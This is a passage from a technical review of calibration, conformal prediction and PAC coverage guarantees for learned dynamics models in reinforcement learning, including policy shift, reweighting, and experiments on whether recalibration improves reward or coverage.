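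If only the type of ground matters for the robot that moves from 50% to 80% rough ground, rough examples get weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and smooth ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With 50 calibration examples of each kind and a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction leaves the 9 highest scores above the cutoff. If all 9 come from rough ground, the intervals miss about a fifth of outcomes there, and coverage under the new policy is about 84%. For a new input on rough ground, the weighted method leaves only 5 scores above the cutoff, raising coverage to about 91%. The weights reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², from 100 to 74.

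A very large weight makes the prediction set useless, because the set then contains every possible outcome. In this example, that happens when an input is more than about 11 times as common under the new policy as under the old one, which pushes its own mass above 10%. The ratio exists only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. With continuous actions, a planner that always executes its best action has no density, so both policies need some randomness.

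The agent knows its own action probabilities, but not how often the new policy will visit each state. It could estimate this from simulated rollouts, but those rely on the same model whose errors it is trying to measure. It could also run the new policy and record the states, but then it would observe the next states too and could calibrate on them directly, without reweighting. Reweighting is therefore most useful when the agent makes a single decision and the distribution of states stays the same, because the weight w is then the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities.

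Mittal and Gupta also bound the cost of an estimated ratio ŵ, fitted on data independent of the calibration set. Reweighting the old distribution by ŵ produces some distribution Q̂, for which ŵ is the exact ratio. Weighted conformal prediction therefore covers at least 1 − ε under Q̂. The total variation distance TV(Q, Q̂) is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. Coverage is such an event, so under the intended distribution Q,

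Pr( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε − TV(Q, Q̂).

The distance is at most the average of |w − ŵ| over the old data. A user can estimate w by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. With equally many of each, the classifier's odds that an input is new estimate w. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage falls by at most √(2Δ)/γ if the classifier's outputs stay between γ and 1 − γ and its average log loss exceeds the best possible by Δ. With γ = 0.05, Δ must be below about 1/8,000,000 to guarantee that coverage falls by at most one percentage point. In their robot experiment, the distance was under one percentage point, although this bound allowed about 20.

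These guarantees are marginal, not PAC, so coverage with a single calibration set can be well below the target, especially when a few examples have most of the total weight.

### PAC guarantees under a shift

A PAC guarantee can survive a small distribution shift without reweighting. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the old and new distributions differ by at most ρ in total variation distance, guaranteed coverage falls by at most ρ. This holds for both the marginal and PAC versions, for the same reason as in Mittal and Gupta's bound.

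This applies to the trajectory sets in the previous section. Suppose the total variation distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities is at most 1% in every state. The two policies can then be simulated together so that, whenever they are in the same state, they choose the same action with probability at least 99%. Over 20 steps they produce identical runs with probability at least 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so ρ is at most about 18 points. A set that covers 99% of the old policy's runs therefore covers at least about 81% of the new policy's.

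For larger shifts, *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) turns the old calibration set into a smaller one from the new distribution. The method keeps each example with probability w(x)/b, where w(x) is the example's weight and b is the largest possible weight. If the weights are known, the remaining examples are independent draws from the new distribution, so the PAC threshold rule applies to them and the PAC guarantee holds in full.

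On average, only n/b examples remain. In the rough-ground example b is 1.6, so about 62 of 100 are left. Certifying a 1% miss rate at δ = 10⁻⁵ requires 1,146 remaining examples, which means starting with about 115,000 old ones if b = 100.

When the weights are unknown, Park, Lee and colleagues use an interval for each. They assume the highest weight in the interval for every calibration example that the set misses and the lowest for every one it covers. If, with probability 1 − δ_w, every interval contains the true weight, then the set has a miss rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w. To get the intervals, they group inputs into bins and count the old and new inputs in each. This requires assuming a smoothness constant that limits how much the densities vary within a bin, and they leave a rigorous way of setting it to future work.

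The experiments tested the method on images, not dynamics. With 50,000 calibration images in mixed styles and a 10% limit on missed labels, ordinary PAC sets missed the correct label for 36.3% of infographics. The corrected sets missed 7.8%, but contained an average of 216 of the 345 possible labels, up from 36.

For whole runs, the agent can compute the weights exactly if the starting states keep the same distribution. The state occupancies then drop out, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s) at all its steps. But this product can be very large. If the new policy can be up to twice as likely as the old one to take an action at each of 20 steps, b is about a million, and certifying the 1% miss rate takes over a billion old runs. If the ratio never exceeds 1.1, b is 6.7 and about 7,700 runs are enough.

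### Limiting the change of policy

Small policy changes are therefore affordable, and an agent can control how much it changes. The method of Prinster and colleagues starts from a safe policy π_safe and an optimised but untested policy π_new. It mixes them by capping the ratio between them at a number β:

π_β(a | x) is proportional to min( π_new(a | x), β · π_safe(a | x) ).

A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β reproduces the optimised one. The method raises β step by step and, at each value, estimates the policy's average loss from reweighted calibration data, with an allowance for the new example. It keeps the last β before this estimate first exceeds the tolerance α.

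For example, a car might slide on a bend 10% of the time when it goes fast and never when it goes slowly. The safe policy goes fast 10% of the time and the optimised policy 80%. With β = 2, the capped values are 0.2 for both speeds, so the mixed policy goes fast half the time and slides 5% of the time. If the tolerance is 5%, β = 2 is the largest value allowed when data are plentiful.

The theorem assumes that the starting policy's true risk is at most α, that the losses lie between 0 and some maximum B, and that the method knows the exact weights. It guarantees

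expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · e,

where e measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is swapped for another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and e = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. Exact weights take too long to compute, so the method uses estimates in practice.

This guarantee is also marginal, and it limits the policy's loss but does not cover the model's predictions. It also requires the distribution of contexts x to stay the same. That is plausible for medical questions, one of Prinster and colleagues' applications. A robot's later states, however, depend on its earlier actions, so only the starting state qualifies as a context, and the action has to be the whole sequence of commands. This makes the ratio a product over all the steps again.

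The two papers by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead allow for how much a policy change can increase the error. In the 2025 method, the agent runs its current policy n times and computes a PAC threshold for the largest error in a run. It then calculates how far other agents' paths (a pedestrian's, for example) could move if its commands change by a given amount, and widens the margin to match. The wider margin is valid for the next policy, and the agent repeats the process with that policy. The 2026 method applies the same idea to the errors of a learned dynamics model.

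The agent must start with a margin known to be safe and know limits on how strongly the environment reacts to its actions. These limits, called Lipschitz constants, can make the margin very large over long horizons. If a difference between two runs can grow by half at every step, it can grow 3,300-fold in 20 steps. Each update also needs fresh runs. The 2025 method lowers the allowed miss rate by the same amount as Vovk's simple formula, so with a 10% target and δ = 0.05, the agent needs at least 150 runs to keep the allowed rate above zero.

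### Adjusting the sets after each outcome

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no attempt to predict the shift. It widens the sets after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use it to keep a model-based agent safe while it learns. At step k the sets aim for a miss rate ε_k, which changes by the rule

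ε_{k+1} = ε_k + η (ε − m_k),

where m_k is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. Adding up the changes over K steps and rearranging gives

average miss rate = ε + (ε₁ − ε_{K+1}) / (ηK).

If the set contains every outcome when ε_k is below 0 and is empty when ε_k is above 1, then ε_k never moves more than η outside the range from 0 to 1. The last term therefore shrinks to zero. With η = 0.01, the average is within about 10 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within about one point after 10,000. The bound requires no assumption about the data, so it holds under any policy shift.

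However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average. If every tenth step is an icy bend and the set misses at every bend and nowhere else, the miss rate is exactly 10%. The correction also comes after the miss, which may be too late to keep the car safe, and gives no information about a policy the agent has not yet tried. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for control.

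Zhou and colleagues state a 1 − α safety probability for individual steps. Their proof derives this from ordinary conformal prediction, which requires every ordering of the scores to be equally likely. They acknowledge that data from a dynamical system can easily violate this requirement.

### A confidence band for every state and action

Proofs about exploration often assume something much stronger than average coverage. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) write the next state as f(s, a) plus noise. After t episodes the model has an estimate μ_t(s, a) of f and an uncertainty σ_t(s, a). They call the model calibrated if there are numbers β_t such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

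|f(s, a) − μ_t(s, a)| ≤ β_t σ_t(s, a) for every s, a and t at once.

This is a uniform confidence band. Its definition does not depend on a distribution of inputs, so if the band holds, it holds at every input any policy visits and at every step of every run. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* by Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) uses "calibrated" in yet another sense, to describe a training loss whose minimisers also minimise the loss the designer cares about.

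Exploration needs the stronger condition because it deliberately causes policy shift. Curi and colleagues' algorithm, H-UCRL, plans as if the agent could choose the most favourable dynamics within the band. For each coordinate of the state, it picks a number between −1 and 1 and moves that coordinate of the predicted next state by that fraction of the band's width. If the band contains the true f, the predicted return is at least as high as the best achievable return. When the real return falls short of the prediction, the agent must have passed through states where the band was wide, and the data from those states narrow it.

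Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. Curi and colleagues prove that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the model is a Gaussian process, so the average shortfall goes to zero. Their bound contains β^N, where N is the number of steps in an episode, so it depends exponentially on episode length. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method, planning with μ alone and adding a bonus proportional to σ to the reward. They also prove slowly growing regret for Gaussian processes, without the exponential dependence on episode length.

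A Gaussian process satisfies the band condition if f has a finite norm in the function space defined by the process's kernel, which is the function that determines how strongly the values at two inputs are related. A finite norm limits how abruptly f can change. This assumption lets the proofs avoid the earlier impossibility result for coverage at every input. But no finite data set can confirm it, since f could change sharply between two recorded inputs, as the dynamics of a walking robot may.

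Several papers suggest that neural networks can also meet the condition. Curi and colleagues write that these models "can be re-calibrated to satisfy" it, citing Kuleshov and colleagues' method. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) also states that one-step neural predictions can be recalibrated. Sukhija and colleagues state that their guarantees extend to well-calibrated Bayesian neural networks.

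Recalibration does not give a uniform band, meaning one that holds for every transition. Suppose a model's error is below 0.1 metres per second everywhere except in a small region, where it is 1 metre per second, and that this region contains one in 10,000 held-out transitions. A band of ±0.1 covers 99.99% of the held-out transitions but fails in that region. A calibration set of 1,000 independent transitions has about a 90% chance of containing no example from the region. If the error makes the region look rewarding, an optimistic planner will go there in the next episode.

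The two conditions also concern different quantities. Recalibration corrects forecasts of the next state, including its noise, while the band has to contain the function f. The flat model in the earlier two-state example is calibrated for the policy that collected the data, but its average prediction is wrong for every action. If the model assigns no uncertainty to that average (σ = 0), no choice of β makes the band contain f.

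If σ is positive everywhere and the errors are bounded, a large enough β makes the band valid. But held-out data cannot show how large β must be, and a large β makes the regret bound too loose to be useful. For H-UCRL with 20-step episodes, doubling β multiplies the regret bound by about a million.

Curi and colleagues defend the practice on the grounds that their algorithm, H-UCRL, needs good intervals only one step ahead, which they consider feasible, citing Malik and colleagues. Thompson sampling, a competing method, plans a whole episode with one randomly drawn model and needs models that are accurate over the entire run. In Curi and colleagues' experiments, H-UCRL with an ensemble of five networks reliably swung up a pendulum when large actions were penalised, while the other methods left it hanging down. Sukhija and colleagues had similar success with a remote-controlled car, which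 learned a parking manoeuvre with drifting in 20 episodes. Without the bonus for uncertainty, the same base method succeeded in only one of five attempts.

Exploration can also correct some violations of the band. If the model is too optimistic about a region, the agent goes there, collects data and improves the model. If the model is too pessimistic, the agent may never visit the region, so the error can go uncorrected, as Malik and colleagues warned. For a safety constraint, the optimistic error is the dangerous one, because the robot may fall during the visit that would correct it. Ganguly and colleagues use the band for such constraints, so their guarantee against violating them depends on a condition that recalibrating a neural network does not establish.

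## Experiments on whether recalibration improves reward

Recalibration might still help an agent earn more reward in situations that no proof covers. Researchers can test this by running the same agent with and without recalibration. Malik and colleagues did this in 2019 and reported gains on all three problems they tried: choosing between options with unknown rewards, ordering stock for a supermarket, and controlling simulated robots. Later results are mixed, and few later studies change only the calibration.

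### Choosing between uncertain options

In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees a description x of the current case, picks one of several actions (called arms) and receives a reward that depends on both. Its choice has no effect on the next case, so there are no dynamics to learn. Malik and colleagues used LinUCB, an algorithm that assumes each arm's expected reward is a linear function of x. LinUCB forecasts a normal distribution for each arm, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and picks the arm with the highest value of

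μ + ασ.

In LinUCB, the larger α is, the more the agent favours arms whose rewards it is unsure about. The experiments compared LinUCB with and without recalibrated forecasts on 2,000 examples from each data set, and averaged the total reward over ten trials.

| Data set | LinUCB | Recalibrated LinUCB | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (synthetic) | 1,209.8 ± 12.1 | 1,210.3 ± 12.1 | 1,231.8 |
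| Beta (synthetic) | 1,176.3 ± 11.9 | 1,174.6 ± 12.0 | 1,202.3 |
| Mushroom | 1,429.4 ± 154.0 | 1,676.1 ± 164.1 | 3,122.0 |
| Covertype | 558.1 ± 3.5 | 677.8 ± 5.0 | 1,200.0 |
| Adult | 131.3 ± 1.2 | 198.9 ± 4.7 | 1,200.0 |
| Census | 207.6 ± 1.7 | 603.7 ± 3.8 | 1,200.0 |

The synthetic data satisfy the linear assumption, so LinUCB's forecasts should already be calibrated there, and recalibration made no difference. The assumption can fail on the four real data sets, and recalibration raised the average reward on all of them. We would expect this pattern if better calibration caused the gains. The Mushroom result is weak evidence because the error ranges overlap. Even with recalibration, the agent earned only 17% to 56% of the best possible reward on the real data, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the limits of linear models.

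Tuning LinUCB's α might produce the same gains more simply. If all arms share one recalibrator, the corrected 90% quantile of every forecast is the same fixed quantile of the original forecast. With the ten-point curve from the robot speed example, this is the original 98% quantile, and picking the arm where it is highest amounts to raising α from 1.28 to 2.05. Recalibrated LinUCB is then ordinary LinUCB with a different α, which changes as the curve is refitted. The experiment did not include a version with a tuned α, so it cannot show whether tuning would have worked as well. Recalibration would still have the advantage of setting α from the data.

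### Ordering stock for a supermarket

The second experiment used sales records for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. Each day the agent orders perishable goods. If it orders too little, some demand goes unmet (a stockout), and if it orders too much, goods spoil. The agent loses one unit of reward for each unit of unmet demand or spoiled goods.

Malik and colleagues trained a neural network with dropout on sales from January 2014 to May 2016 to forecast sales for each of the next five days. The planner generated 5,000 random five-day plans, estimated the expected reward of each from 300 draws from the model, and placed the first order of the plan with the highest estimate. They tested the planner and a simple rule that keeps 1.5 times the expected demand in stock on sales from June to August 2016. The figures are averages over ten trials.

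| | Recalibrated planner | Uncalibrated planner | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Units of unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

The paper's text gives the improvement as 14%, but these totals imply 18% relative to the uncalibrated planner.

Waste more than doubled while unmet demand fell by almost half, so the uncalibrated planner had been ordering too little. If all goods spoiled after one day, the best order would be the median of the demand forecast, because waste and stockouts carry the same penalty. Recalibration moves the median when forecasts are biased. Much of the gain could therefore come from correcting forecasts that were too low, and raising every forecast by a fixed percentage might have worked too. The simple rule does something similar, but with only one safety factor, 1.5, which led to more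 waste than stockouts.

Customers in this experiment want the same amount whatever the agent orders, so policy shift is not a problem. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether recalibration would help a robot, whose actions determine which states its model has to predict.

### Controlling simulated robots

Only the third experiment recalibrated a model of dynamics that the agent's own actions influence. Malik and colleagues added their sigmoid recalibrators to PE-DS, the variant of PETS described earlier, and kept the planner and training settings of Chua and colleagues. They used three tasks from Chua and colleagues' paper: a pole on a cart, a robot arm that pushes an object, and half-cheetah. On half-cheetah, the recalibrated agent came close to the best known reward, which they took to be the final reward of Soft Actor-Critic, after about 180,000 steps. They reported that this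 was 50% fewer samples than the previous leading method needed. On the other two tasks, the recalibrated agent did at least as well as the original.

The published curves show the highest reward so far, averaged over ten runs. Such a curve can never fall, so it hides any later drop in performance. It also favours agents with more variable returns. For example, if two agents have normally distributed returns that both average 5,000 per episode, with standard deviations of 200 and 400, their best results after ten episodes will average about 5,310 and 5,620.

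Malik and colleagues measured how reward changed when they added a recalibration step to the agent, but their experiment does not show that better calibration caused the change, because the step also altered other properties of the forecasts. In the early cart-pole trials, the recalibrated model was better calibrated, more accurate, and had narrower intervals. More accurate predictions would help a planner even if the probabilities were no better calibrated. By later trials, the two models' uncertainties were almost the same. Each agent also collects its own training data, so a good early trial can improve every later model.

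The cause is especially hard to identify in half-cheetah. The reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large torques, and the expected speed at the next step depends only on the mean of the forecast. Widening the forecast evenly on both sides would therefore not change that step's expected reward. It could affect the plan only through later steps, where the dynamics are nonlinear. Comparing against a correction that shifts only the mean would have helped separate the effect of the mean from that of the spread.

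Malik and colleagues did not test recalibration with other planners on these tasks, or with the trajectory-sampling version of PETS. They also did not report how often the agents' intervals contained the next state, so the gain in reward does not show that the intervals reached any particular coverage.

### A different model inside PETS

*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) replaces the ensemble in PETS with a model designed for calibrated forecasts many steps ahead. One network predicts a single next state. A modern Hopfield network, which acts as a searchable memory, then looks up the errors the first network made in similar situations. Similarity depends on the current state, the starting state and the time step. The average of these errors corrects the prediction, and their quantiles give the prediction intervals.

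The table gives the reward on four tasks. PE is an ensemble of probabilistic networks, and DE is an ensemble of networks that each predict one value. TS, E and MM are ways of carrying uncertainty from one step to the next. TS is trajectory sampling, E passes on only the mean, and MM fits one normal distribution to all the predictions. PE-TS is standard PETS.

| Task | HopCast | PE-TS | PE-E | PE-MM | DE-TS | DE-E | DE-MM |
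|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 181 ± 2.3 | 183 | 180 | 181 | 181 | 179 | 177 |
| Pusher | −45 ± 4.3 | −46 | −48 | −46 | −93 | −95 | −97 |
| Reacher | −44 ± 3.4 | −43 | −44 | −45 | −96 | −93 | −94 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,170 ± 40 | 7,100 | 5,700 | 200 | 3,950 | 3,800 | 190 |

HopCast scored slightly higher than standard PETS on two tasks and slightly lower on the other two. The gains were 70 points (1%) on half-cheetah and one point (about 2%) on the pusher task. Shahid and Fleming took the other agents' scores from Chua and colleagues instead of rerunning those agents, and the table gives no error ranges for those scores. They also replaced the whole model, including its average predictions, so even a large gain would not have shown that calibration was responsible. The table omits PE-DS, the variant that Malik and colleagues recalibrated.

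How uncertainty is carried forward can matter a great deal. In the half-cheetah row, the same type of ensemble earned a reward of 7,100 with trajectory sampling and 200 with moment matching. In separate prediction tests, Shahid and Fleming found trajectory sampling the best calibrated of the three methods and moment matching the worst. But on the other three tasks, the choice of method hardly affected the reward.

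### Recalibration in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation allows a more direct test. An agent looks for the lowest value of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. It fits a probabilistic model to the values it has seen, evaluates the function where the model predicts the largest expected improvement, and repeats. As in reinforcement learning, the agent's choices determine its data, though there are no states or rollouts.

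In *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested four types of model with 1,000 runs each. Every run had 10 random evaluations followed by 90 that the agent chose. They then repeated the runs with the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues, holding out one data point at a time. The table gives the calibration error on test data and the final gap between the best value found and the true minimum.

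| Model | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, recalibrated | Final gap, original | Final gap, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.5614 | 0.5858 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
| Gaussian process | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| Random forest | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.0316 | 0.0396 |

Recalibration improved the calibration of every model, but the final gap grew for three of them and barely changed for the Gaussian process. Results varied too much between runs to conclude that recalibration did harm. Recalibration again brought no significant improvement in a second test, which involved tuning a neural network that recognises handwritten digits.

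This study also shows that comparing different types of model can mislead. Across all four types, worse calibration went with a larger final gap (a correlation of 0.16), because some types are better than others at both calibration and finding the minimum. Within the deep ensembles, Gaussian processes and random forests, the correlation was close to zero, and within the Bayesian neural networks it was negative.

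Foldager and colleagues suggest that there are too few data for recalibration to work well. By the DKW inequality, with 95% confidence, a curve fitted to 100 independent values can be off by up to 13.6 percentage points, and one fitted to the first 10 by up to 43 points. Values that the agent chose itself are not independent, so the error may be larger.

*Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reports the opposite result for a method that keeps updating the recalibrator as data arrive. The method found lower values on all four test functions, averaged over five runs. On SixHump, the average improved from −0.378 to −1.029, close to the true minimum of about −1.03. The error ranges overlap on two of the other functions. Both results could be right because the two studies used different recalibration methods, but the null result comes from far more runs and functions.

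### Changing only the scale of the uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only from a fixed record of transitions. A common approach trains the policy inside a learned model and replaces the reward r with r − λσ, where σ is the model's uncertainty and λ is a chosen weight. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, notes that λ can absorb a constant-factor error in σ. For example, if σ is half its correct value everywhere, doubling λ compensates exactly. Recalibration that only multiplies σ by a constant therefore adds nothing once λ is tuned.

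The scale of σ can matter a lot when the penalty weight is not tuned. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a study of legged robots, a moderate penalty raised the success rate on slippery ground by 16 percentage points over no penalty. A weight ten times larger, which has the same effect as overstating σ tenfold, reduced performance. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found that strong penalties generally hurt performance and that a small one did about as well as none. In that setting, even a perfectly scaled σ might not have helped much.

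Agents can also use the same uncertainty as an exploration bonus. Sukhija and colleagues' theory assumes a calibrated model and specifies how large the bonus should be, but in their experiments they tuned its weight automatically. Their gains therefore show that uncertainty can be useful for exploration, but not that it has to be calibrated.

Changing the weight on an uncertainty penalty does not help if σ is large in the wrong places. Wang penalized a navigating robot for uncertain predictions, and collisions rose from 26% of episodes with no penalty to 30% and then 34% as the weight increased. Making σ 50% larger or smaller did not change this pattern. The model was often most uncertain in open space, while moving obstacles were fairly predictable once the robot had seen them. A penalty based on the distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1%. Wang limits the conclusion to tasks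 with hidden information and abrupt drops in reward, such as those from collisions, and says uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in smooth, fully observed tasks.

A correction that varies with the situation could avoid part of this problem. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, argue that a single correction for all inputs cannot steer a planner towards more predictable states. Their method groups situations by camera image, speed and action, and scales the forecast's spread separately in each group. In simulation, planning with this method was about as safe and effective as planning with methods that need calibration data from the test environment. This supports using local calibration for planning, but it does not test the single curve that Malik and colleagues use.

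### Where the question stands

Other recent gains come from agents that change several things at once. Frauenknecht and colleagues removed the randomness added by switching between networks and stopped rollouts when too much error had built up. Their agent clearly outperformed MBPO, a standard method that trains a model-free agent on short rollouts, on several simulated robots, but its learning was unstable on a humanoid. *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026) reports higher returns than Soft Actor-Critic in three environments, but the 95% interval for the difference from MBPO included zero in all three.

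The evidence is clearer when the aim is to estimate the value of a fixed policy. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrated the weights that adjust old data to a new policy. On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, the average error in the estimated value fell from 2.99 to 0.71. But a more accurate estimate for one policy does not necessarily help an agent find a better policy, and this method calibrates weights rather than a dynamics model.

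None of these later studies repeats the 2019 robot experiment by running the same ensemble and planner with and without a recalibrator and measuring both return and held-out calibration. Singh provides related evidence from a released robot model whose uncertainty ranks errors well but understates their size. That study trained no policy, so it does not measure how much the miscalibration reduces reward.

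## Experiments that measure coverage of learned dynamics models

Coverage is easier to test than reward. A researcher fits prediction sets on one batch of runs, collects a second batch under the same policy, and counts how many outcomes fall outside the sets. The test needs no planner, so the researcher doesn't have to separate the effect of better probabilities from the effect of better average predictions. Since 2020, several groups have tested learned dynamics models this way. Some of their methods have a PAC guarantee for whole runs, others have a marginal guarantee for a single step, and one has no guarantee.

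### Half-cheetah under a fixed policy

In the 2020 paper that pointed out the missing guarantee, Park and colleagues compared calibrated forecasts with PAC sets on half-cheetah. They used a probabilistic neural network like those in PETS and kept the policy fixed. Their calibration set had 5,000 runs of 20 steps each. They asked for sets that miss at most 1% of whole runs (ε = 0.01), with at most a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to more misses than that (δ = 10⁻⁵). At this sample size, the threshold rule allows 22 misses, which corresponds to missing about 0.46% of new runs on average.

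Park and colleagues compared the PAC sets with ellipsoids based on the forecaster's own probabilities. For each starting state, they took the smallest ellipsoid around the predicted run that contained 99% of the forecast probability. They did this both before and after temperature scaling, which here multiplies each step's variance by a constant. If the forecasts were correct, these ellipsoids would miss 1% of runs. Both versions missed more than 1%, while the PAC sets stayed within the limit.

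Ellipsoids of this kind are fragile because a run has so many coordinates. Suppose each state has 17 coordinates, so that a run of 20 steps has 340, and the errors are normal and independent. If the forecaster understates every standard deviation by 10%, its 99% ellipsoid contains only about 31% of runs. Coverage can also fall short when every variance is correct. If each coordinate's error stays the same through all 20 steps, the 99% ellipsoid misses about 26% of runs, because the forecast treats the 20 errors as independent when a large error at one step is equally large at all the others.

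The threshold rule corrects both faults because it counts real runs. The ellipsoid's radius has to grow by about 12% in the first case and 34% in the second to reach the PAC rule's average coverage. Park and colleagues did not test the recalibration method of Malik and colleagues, but these results also suggest that it would not have been enough, because it corrects each coordinate's one-step-ahead predictions but not the dependence between steps.

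The remaining half-cheetah tests compared only the size of the sets. Temperature scaling made the sets much smaller. Summing the predicted variances along the run also shrank them significantly, but by less.

Calibrating this one policy took 100,000 environment steps, more than half of the roughly 180,000 that Malik and colleagues' agent needed to learn the task.

### Stopping a robot before it collides

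Park, Li and colleagues tested a guarantee that still holds after one particular change of policy. Their robot moves through rooms in AI Habitat, an indoor simulator, and has to avoid furniture using only camera images. A learned policy steers it towards a goal but completes only about 30% of runs safely.

A second network, trained on 500 runs, estimates the probability that the current state is "unrecoverable" instead of predicting the next state. A state is unrecoverable if, after one more step under the learned policy, the robot can no longer brake in time. When this probability reaches a cutoff γ, the robot stops and the run ends. Otherwise, the run ends at the goal.

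A higher cutoff lets the robot reach its goal more often but also lets more collisions through. To choose it, Park, Li and colleagues recorded 20,000 further runs of the learned policy without the stopping rule and used the bound

Pr(unsafe run) ≤ Pr(the learned policy reaches an unrecoverable state) × Pr(the network fails to flag that state).

They replaced both probabilities on the right-hand side with the upper ends of Clopper–Pearson intervals and chose the largest γ that kept the product at or below 10%. This gives a PAC guarantee on whole runs. With probability at least 99% over the calibration data, at most 10% of runs are unsafe.

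A guarantee based on old runs still holds when the stopping rule is added, because the rule can only cut a run short. Until the robot stops, it does exactly what it would have done without the rule, so every collision with the rule in place matches a collision in the old data that the network failed to flag in time. Other changes to the robot's behaviour would normally void the guarantee, and this argument does not apply to a planner that chooses new actions.

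In the tests, the robot met the required 90% safety rate but reached its goal less often. If about 70% of the learned policy's runs are unsafe and at most 10% are allowed to be, the robot has to stop early in at least 60% of runs. A stopped robot counts as safe, so a robot that never moved would score 100%, and the safety rate is therefore not very informative on its own.

A cutoff fixed at γ = 0.5 failed to meet the safety requirement, as did setting γ equal to the permitted share of unsafe runs when that share was 3%. Histogram binning, which uses the observed frequencies without a margin for sampling error, did about as well as the guaranteed method because sampling error is small with 20,000 runs. The guaranteed method accepts a cutoff only if the observed frequencies give a product of about 9.3% or less, whereas histogram binning accepts up to 10%. With fewer calibration runs the margin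 grows, and Park, Li and colleagues found that the robot then stopped more cautiously.

### Intervals for forecasts many steps ahead

HopCast, the model with a searchable memory of past errors, has no coverage guarantee. Shahid and Fleming measured its coverage on five simulated systems, including the chaotic Lorenz equations and a predator-prey model. They tested each system at three levels of measurement noise, for 15 cases in total. The models predicted 300 to 400 steps forward, with no agent and no actions. The table compares HopCast with three ways of carrying uncertainty forward through an ensemble of probabilistic networks.

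| Method | Calibration error | Typical gap between nominal and actual coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopCast | 0.046 | 7 points | 9.03 |
| Trajectory sampling | 0.075 | 9 points | 11.48 |
| Passing on only the mean | 0.21 | 15 points | 7.56 |
| Moment matching | 0.68 | 27 points | 3.63 |

The calibration error is again a sum of squared gaps, here over nine intervals from 10% to 90%. Dividing it by nine and taking the square root gives the typical gap. Moment matching had by far the narrowest intervals, but only because it was badly overconfident.

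HopCast did better than trajectory sampling on average, but not in every case. Its calibration error was lower in 10 of the 15 cases and higher in five, including all three for the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell. HopCast had the lowest error of all four methods in seven cases. Its intervals were narrower than those of trajectory sampling in 14 cases. The average widths are a poor guide to most of the systems, because the Lorenz equations, whose variables cover a large range, account for about 80% of HopCast's average width.

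HopCast's coverage may look better than it would be in use, for two reasons. First, the width of its intervals depends on the sequence length, a setting that Shahid and Fleming tuned by hand, training the model several times until the calibration curve came close to the diagonal. Second, they shuffled the individual steps of all runs before dividing them into training and test data. HopCast's memory can therefore contain a test step's immediate neighbours from the same run, which have almost the same errors. The errors in memory might match less well on entirely new runs.

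Shahid and Fleming measured coverage separately for each step and coordinate. They did not measure how many runs stayed inside their intervals throughout. HopCast's intervals are meant only for runs that are no longer than its training runs and use the same time step.

### Forecasting safety from camera images

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) forecast the probability that a robot will still be safe a given number of steps ahead, using only recent camera images and the robot's actions. They tested a simulated racing car that has to stay on its track, a simulated cart-pole whose pole has to stay within six degrees of upright, and a small physical "donkey car" that has to stay in its lane. Some of their models predict safety directly from the images. Others are world models that compress each image into a short list of numbers, forecast how the list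 will change, and classify the forecast situation as safe or unsafe.

Mao and colleagues first recalibrated each model with a standard method such as isotonic regression. This worked much better in simulation than on the physical donkey car. With eight models and three forecast horizons per robot, the estimated calibration error after recalibration was below two percentage points in 42 of 48 simulated cases, but in only 2 of 24 cases on the donkey car. In the worst donkey car case, the error fell only from 27 points to 24. A lack of data may be part of the reason. The donkey car's images had to be labelled by hand and numbered just over 10,000, whereas the simulators supplied hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

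They then used conformal prediction to bound the error that remained.

1. Sort held-out forecasts into bins with equal numbers of examples.
2. Draw many random samples from each bin, with replacement.
3. For each sample, compute the gap between the average forecast and the share of examples in which the robot was in fact safe.
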